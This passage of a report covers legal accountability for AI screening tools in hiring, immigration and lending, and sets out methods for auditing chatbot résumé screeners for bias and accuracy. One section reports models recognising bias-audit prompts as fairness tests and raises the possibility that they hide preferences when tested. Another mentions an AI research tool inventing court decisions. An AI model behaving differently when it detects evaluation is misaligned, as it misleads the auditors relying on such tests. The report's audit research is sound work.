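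Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, except when the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general must issue detailed rules by January 1, 2027, and published an interim draft on October 6. He had said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. An applicant could worry instead that the promise leaves too much unenforced, since carelessly ignoring an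 appeal may be neither egregious nor intentional.

California's privacy regulations instead require a business either to let people opt out of automated decisions or to offer an appeal to a person who can overturn them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer is exempt if it uses the technology solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many employers that use résumé screeners will probably claim this exemption.

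### How Canadian courts review assisted decisions

As far as published accounts show, Kémy Adé's refusal never reached a judge, but Canada's Federal Court has handled many challenges to immigration decisions made with software support. In these cases the court checks whether the process was fair and whether the decision was reasonable, meaning justified, transparent and intelligible. It doesn't decide the application.

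Most of the cases concern Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays case records and helps officers prepare reasons. The immigration department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) begins with *Haghshenas* (2023), in which an applicant argued that AI had helped refuse his work permit. Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. He held that whether a decision is reasonable doesn't depend on whether AI was used.

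Later applicants did better when they attacked the reasons instead of the software.

| Case | Argument or problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook made the assessment unfair | Failed, with no evidence that it caused an omission |
| *Safarian* (2023) | Largely boilerplate reasons that appeared to come from Chinook | Court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical |
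| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer did not respond to a detailed study plan | Court found that the officer had not adequately considered it |
| *Mehrara* (2024) | The officer doubted a career plan without addressing the evidence for it | Court set the refusal aside |

In *Khosravi*, the judge noted that a tool may make a decision unreasonable by giving the officer a truncated view of the application. Neither he nor the judge in *Mehrara* found that Chinook had caused the error.

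This approach would probably have helped Adé, because her lawyer could have compared the robot panels mentioned in the letter with her application without proving that a language model was involved. It helps less when a summary leaves out an important fact and the officer then gives a plausible general reason, because the applicant may see nothing wrong. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants must prove how a tool affected their case but often can't get the information they need.

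Deleted records make a decision harder to contest. The judge in *Mehrara* didn't need the material Chinook had generated, because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was enough to decide the case. But he cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, particularly where it includes risk indicators. That concern is stronger with a language model, because it can introduce facts that are not in the file.

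A chatbot can also undermine a challenge to a decision. Karas reports that in *Hussein* (2025), an applicant's lawyer used an AI research tool that invented court decisions, and submitted them without checking. The lawyer did not disclose the tool despite repeated questions, and the court held that this justified consequences in legal costs.

### The employer, the vendor and the model's maker

The deployer, the organisation that uses a model to make decisions, has the weakest case for blaming someone else because it chose the tool, the question and the cut-off. The judge in the humanities grants case rejected that defence when she called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". Under Colorado's law, private organisations likewise cannot cite their use of an automated system as a defence for failing to meet an obligation under state or federal law.

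A vendor can share the responsibility. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, Derek Mobley says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday's tools go beyond chatbots and include purpose-built software that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting.

Workday argued that its customers, the employers, make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software. She distinguished such software from tools that only apply an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Neither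 ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

A vendor that sells a chatbot-based screener could face the same argument, particularly if the employer asks only whether to shortlist someone and the vendor's prompt supplies the criteria. The argument is weaker against a company that provides the underlying model but doesn't help design the process.

The makers of the leading models also try to limit their responsibility through usage policies. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and migration without human review. Google's December 2024 policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, finance and social welfare. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires customers to have a qualified professional review the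 output in high-risk areas, and to disclose that they use AI. These requirements apply to consumer-facing uses, so they may not cover a screening tool that only an employer's staff see.

These policies are terms between a chatbot's maker and its customers, so a rejected applicant usually can't enforce them. The maker can't easily enforce them either, because it may process a résumé without learning whether anyone reviewed the chatbot's answer.

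Usage policies could affect who pays. Under Colorado's law, courts hearing discrimination claims must assign developers and deployers their shares of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, marketed, documented, configured or contracted for. An employer that violates the developer's policy by letting a general-purpose chatbot reject applicants without review will therefore probably bear the liability alone. The law also voids contracts between developers and deployers that shift one side's liability for its own discrimination to the other, except those that protect developers against unintended uses.

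A company whose model is used in someone else's screening product doesn't count as a developer if it had no actual knowledge of that use. This rule is fair to a company that sells a general tool to millions of customers, but it gives the company little reason to ask how they use it.

Colorado exempts conversational AI that is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions, provided that an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in them. A policy that allows such use with human review may not meet that condition. Whatever the policy says, the exemption would be hard to claim for a chatbot that an employer has configured to screen applicants.

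Dividing fault requires the same records as an appeal. If the employer kept only the programmer's score, nobody can tell whether the vendor's software dropped page two or the model received the page and overlooked it.

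## How to audit an embedded chatbot

An auditor would have to upload PDFs the way applicants do to discover, before any applicant complains, that the software drops page two of some résumés. Someone who pasted clean text into the same model would get correct answers and miss the fault.

### Why the model is only part of the test

An audit has to cover the system as the employer has configured it: the exact model version, the prompt, the answer format, the cut-off, the reviewer and the software that prepares the text. Changing any one of these alone can change who gets an interview, as Roy and colleagues' experiments showed for the answer format.

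The same small bias in scores can affect selection rates differently depending on the cut-off. Suppose a model's scores average 70 for one group and 69.5 for another, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the employer interviews everyone above 70, it selects 50% of the first group and about 48% of the second, a ratio of 0.96. If it raises the cut-off so that only the top 5% of the first group pass, about 4.5% of the second group pass and the ratio falls to 0.90. An auditor who compared only the average scores would find the same half-point gap in both cases.

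Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that passing an audit with one form of answer does not show that a model would pass with the other forms a workflow may use. Wharton similarly notes that different tasks may need different audits, such as hiring and credit risk.

### The correspondence audit

In a correspondence audit, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for one trait, usually the name, and compares the results. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha.

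An auditor can submit every résumé under every name, because a chatbot that receives each one in a separate request can't notice the repetition the way a human recruiter would. Since every name is attached to the same résumés, qualifications can't explain any consistent difference in the chatbot's responses to different names.

The auditor collects applications like those the employer receives and removes anything that reveals identity. The auditor then adds names that people reliably associate with a particular group, submits every version to the live system, and compares the decisions on different versions of the same application.

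The matching is easy to get wrong, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own work. In a side test of different prompt wordings, they assigned names to 12 résumés in a repeating pattern, which accidentally gave Black names to weaker résumés more often. The résumés with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. In the first analysis, rewording the prompt seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared names on the same résumés, the effect was 0.01 points.

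Names are also a weak signal. They can suggest social class as well as race, and a model may not associate a particular name with any group. In the mortgage tests by Bowen and colleagues, the racial gap was much larger when the application stated the applicant's race. An employer whose applicants often mention a women's college or a disability charity should vary those details too.

### Forty thousand requests

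Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether studies of bias disagree because they ask models for different forms of answer. In Martin Lukk's earlier FairFund-Bench (2026), models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked requests side by side. If the same reversal occurred in hiring, an employer could pass or fail an audit by choosing whether the model rates or ranks applicants.

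The audit covered 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, and two with publicly downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. The main test used 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients. Each appeared under 40 names, five for every combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications.

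The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three forms of answer and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's). With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about two look significant (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear.

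The gaps were small and not statistically significant. In hiring, models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, about half the gap in the aid study. In yes-or-no decisions, the models shortlisted Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than white names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. Roy and colleagues, who also tested Indian surnames associated with caste, found little or no effect of names.

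The order of the list had a detectable effect. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every nine lists. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the rankings. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so order mattered at least roughly as much as race or gender, but not provably more. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first would have mistaken some of this effect for racial bias.

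### When the model recognises the test

In some of the rankings, the four applications were identical except for names from four racial or ethnic groups. The models ranked all four applicants equal in every one of these cases. Each model was later shown the request it had received and asked what it was for. Given a list of options, the models chose a test of fairness or bias every time. When they answered in their own words, they described it that way 89% of the time.

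This could mean that models hide their preferences when they recognise a test, or just that they answered correctly, since the prompt allowed ties and a tie is the right answer for otherwise identical applications. The models also gave a tie every time the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described 89% of those requests as fairness tests too. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations, or show which applicant a model would favour in a realistic list, where people differ.

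The remedy was to disguise the test by putting four applications of different quality in each list and rotating the names across lists, so that every racial or ethnic group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. No single list then looked like a test, and the models described only 2% of the lists as one in their own words.

When given answers to choose from, the models identified 70% of the disguised lists as fairness tests. They also chose that answer for 74% of similar lists with no demographic differences, so offering that option probably prompted them to choose it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test should ask an open question.

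### What a null result can rule out

An audit may find no bias because it was too small to detect any. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their analysis could detect bias by adding disparities of known size to the emergency-patient rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
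| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly recovered the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest ranking gap in the aid study was only 0.067 positions, and the test does not show that the analysis would catch a bias that small.

An equivalence test is a more direct way to check that a gap is small. The auditor first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out gaps that large or larger in either direction. An ordinary test only checks for evidence that the gap differs from zero, so it can miss a real gap when the sample is small, whereas a system can't pass an equivalence test with too little data.

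Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, or about one place in every 15 lists. With their first hiring sample of 150 lists, they could rule out only gaps larger than 0.174 positions. After adding 600 more lists, they had a combined estimate of 0.008 positions and could rule out any gap larger than 0.052. Because that limit is below the margin, they could exclude a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring.

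The researchers collected no extra rankings for lending or emergency care. The smallest gaps those tests could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in emergency care, both well above the published gap of 0.067. The researchers could therefore have missed a penalty of the published size in either domain. The ratings from 1 to 5 were more precise, so the researchers could rule out the published gap of 0.090 points in all three domains.

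The hiring result has two weaknesses. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect more lists after seeing the first estimate. The combined test also compared Black and white names, whereas the 0.067 gap in the aid study was a penalty for Asian names.

An employer choosing a margin should start with how many people a gap would affect, rather than simply copy this one. If 10,000 women apply and the system shortlists them 2 percentage points less often than equally qualified men, 200 women lose an interview. The employer has to decide before the test whether it would accept that number.

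The study also doesn't show that any employer's own chatbot is free of these failures. It used short prompts and turned off the models' written reasoning where possible. With reasoning turned on for two models, the rating gap in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. That result is exploratory, but it is another reason to test a chatbot with the settings the employer uses.

### Résumés with a known order of merit

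An auditor has to check that a chatbot screening job applicants selects the better ones, as well as testing it for name bias, because a system that chose by coin toss would pass the bias test. Checking the quality of its selections is difficult without a list of correct answers. Past hiring decisions are a poor substitute because the people who made them may have been wrong or biased.

Castleman and colleagues wrote pairs of résumés that can be compared using the job advertisement alone, without knowing how well either candidate would do the job. A candidate who has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more is better, and two candidates with the same relevant qualifications are equal.

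One audit used 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the hiring platform Greenhouse. A language model split each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a résumé that met exactly the required ones. Removing one, two or three required qualifications from the résumé produced a weaker candidate, and adding preferred ones produced a stronger candidate. To create pairs of equally qualified candidates, the model reworded the same résumé and added signs of race and gender.

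The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with mistakes, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary. They also discarded unequal pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. An employer can repeat the procedure with its own new vacancies, so that a model can't do well only because the test was in its training data.

In the table, the lower figure in each range is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the higher one for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

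| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Abstained when equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
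| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

An auditor needs both equal and unequal pairs, because a model that always abstained would score 100% on the equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal pairs, but it also abstained on many pairs in which one candidate was better. Gemma 3 12B usually found the better candidate, but it also chose between equal candidates most of the time.

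The model used to write the résumés also affects the results. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o-mini picked the better one 90% of the time if Gemini had written the résumés and 74% if Claude had. An audit that used résumés from only one model could therefore make a screener look much better or worse, depending on the model.

Current models would probably do better, but the test has limits that a newer model won't remove. It works only when one candidate has everything the other has. Recruiters often compare people with different strengths, such as one with long experience but no automated testing and another with less experience that includes it, and the employer has to decide how to weigh those strengths. The test also measures whether the model follows the job advertisement, not whether the advertised requirements predict good work. Castleman and colleagues therefore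 treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an employer shortlists about half of its applicants and wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, such as 51% for one group and 49% for another. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). If every application is different, the number it needs in each group is

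(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The employer would need nearly 20,000 applications in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a 1-point gap would take about four times as many.

Pairing reduces the number considerably. Suppose the employer submits each résumé under two names and gets a different decision in 10% of the pairs, with 6% favouring the first name and 4% the second. The gap is still 2 points, but the differences between résumés no longer add random variation:

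(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960 pairs.

That is about 3,900 calls to the model, a fifth as many as before. The reduction depends on how often the two decisions differ. If they were as unrelated as decisions on two different applicants, they would differ in half of the pairs, and the formula would again give 9,800. An audit therefore needs more calls when the model often changes its answer between identical runs.

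Matching applications, by putting every name on every résumé, can help an audit detect much smaller gaps between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test used 12 résumés, 10 names per group and 5 models, which produced 600 yes-or-no decisions for Black names and 600 for white names. Matching let them detect a gap of 0.47 percentage points. With 1,200 unrelated applications, the smallest gap they could reliably detect would have been about 8 points.

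However, that precision applies only to those 12 résumés. Testing a fortieth name on the same résumé reveals little about how the model would treat a different one. An auditor who can make 4,000 calls would usually learn more from 2,000 résumés with two names each than from 100 with 40 each.

Real applicants can't provide such matched pairs, but an employer can generate thousands of test applications in a day. It still needs real applicants' records, because the test applications may not resemble real ones.

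### New York's required audits

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the world's first law requiring companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and notice to applicants.

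According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, an independent auditor must audit a hiring tool every year, and the employer must publish the results, including adverse impact ratios. The employer must also notify applicants which qualifications and characteristics the tool evaluates and how to request an alternative process or accommodation.

*Null Compliance* points out that these audits measure only disparities by race and gender. A tool that selected applicants by coin toss would pass. The audits also wouldn't detect a penalty for disabled applicants, an undefined criterion or a missing page unless the fault affected one race or gender more. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its audit duty, although it has also given rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

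That gives companies a reason not to publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes researchers who wrote that lawyers may tell companies it is less risky to break the law than to provide such evidence. Companies also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer can argue that its recruiters treat the chatbot's score as one factor among several.

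Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they knew of by early November 2024 and found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An outsider can't tell whether the others broke the law, because some may use no such tool in New York or may have concluded that theirs is exempt.

The city agency has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had the most trouble identifying violations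 when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's article, reports that the city's enforcement agency found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about hiring tools, the city routed only three correctly. The agency had received two complaints, but this low number is weak evidence of good practice because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

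DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency promised changes. By November 2026 it had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine. That warning is about the agency's work in general, so it doesn't show that checks on hiring tools have improved.

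An agency could search more effectively if it didn't depend on employers' disclosures. For example, it could ask vendors for lists of their New York customers, or send matched test applications to large employers. More frequent checks alone would not add validity, disability or text extraction to the required audit.

### What US bank guidance covers

Banks have long tested their models. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance asked banks to validate a model before relying on it, monitor its results and have independent staff challenge it. These practices work well for a credit scorecard.

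The three main federal banking regulators replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The new version still emphasizes testing, validation and monitoring but excludes generative and agentic AI, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators also withdrew their 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

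The guidance tells a bank how to validate a logistic regression that estimates default risk, but it doesn't cover asking a chatbot for the same percentage. Regulators may understandably not want to set rules for a technology that changes every few months, but they have left out the tool whose estimates are least likely to be based on the bank's own loans.

Even for a scorecard, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is not binding, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may be more likely to buy a packaged chatbot than build a model, so many of them fall outside the guidance's focus because of both their size and their use of a chatbot.

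In April the regulators said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On November 4 the OCC addressed part of the gap for its own examiners by issuing a framework for evaluating how banks use "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

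Under the OCC's framework, a system's risk depends on what could happen if it fails rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises other suggestions that fit chatbots well. A bank may reassess a use after a material change, adapt its testing to answers that vary between runs, and monitor rare harmful errors as well as average performance.

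These are considerations for examiners, and the framework imposes no requirements on banks. An examiner could ask why a bank had never retested its chatbot after an update, but could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken. Lending law still applies, so a bank that can't accurately explain why it refused credit may violate Regulation B, whatever the examiner asks.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State examiners may use this material but don't have to.

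### An audit in order

Since neither New York's law nor the bank guidance requires a full test, an organisation has to design its own. It should first test whether the system can recognise a qualified applicant, because a test for bias means little if it can't. The organisation should set the pass marks before it sees any results. For the backend programming job, the audit could run as follows.

1. Define the criterion. The employer decides, for example, whether a résumé must mention SQL or whether three years of backend work is enough. Two people then try out the definition on sample résumés, as with the rewritten grants prompt.

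2. Test sensitivity. The auditor removes one required qualification at a time from complete résumés, uploads both versions and counts how often the final outcome changes as the written rules say it should. With 200 pairs, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Some files should have the qualification only on page two, in a second column or on a scanned page, to test the text extraction.

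3. Test invariance. The auditor changes details that shouldn't matter, such as names, layout and the order of applicants, and attaches every name to every résumé. Adding a disparity of known size checks that the analysis can detect one, and an equivalence test checks whether the remaining gap is small enough. For a lender, the details should include the applicant's neighbourhood and writing style.

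4. Test repeatability. The auditor submits the same files at least twice, at busy and quiet times, and counts the individual decisions that change, not just the totals.

5. Compare the results with real outcomes. A lender can check estimated risks against defaults. An employer can follow the people it hired, but it also needs someone to read a random sample of rejected files without seeing the model's answer. If 300 such files contain no wrongful rejection, the true rate among rejected applicants is probably below 1%.

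6. Check the reasons. The auditor compares each stated reason with the original file, then changes the fact it cites and runs the file again. If the system rejected an applicant for lacking SQL, adding SQL should usually change the result or produce a different valid reason.

7. Test the appeal process. The auditor submits a test application, deletes a page from the text that the model receives, and complains about the rejection. The person handling the complaint should be able to find the missing page, have the application decided again, and identify other applicants whose files lost a page.

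8. Retest after every change. The employer keeps the test files and runs them again whenever anyone changes the model version, prompt, extraction software, cut-off or instructions to reviewers. If the vendor can update the model without notice, the employer should also run a small fixed set of files every week.
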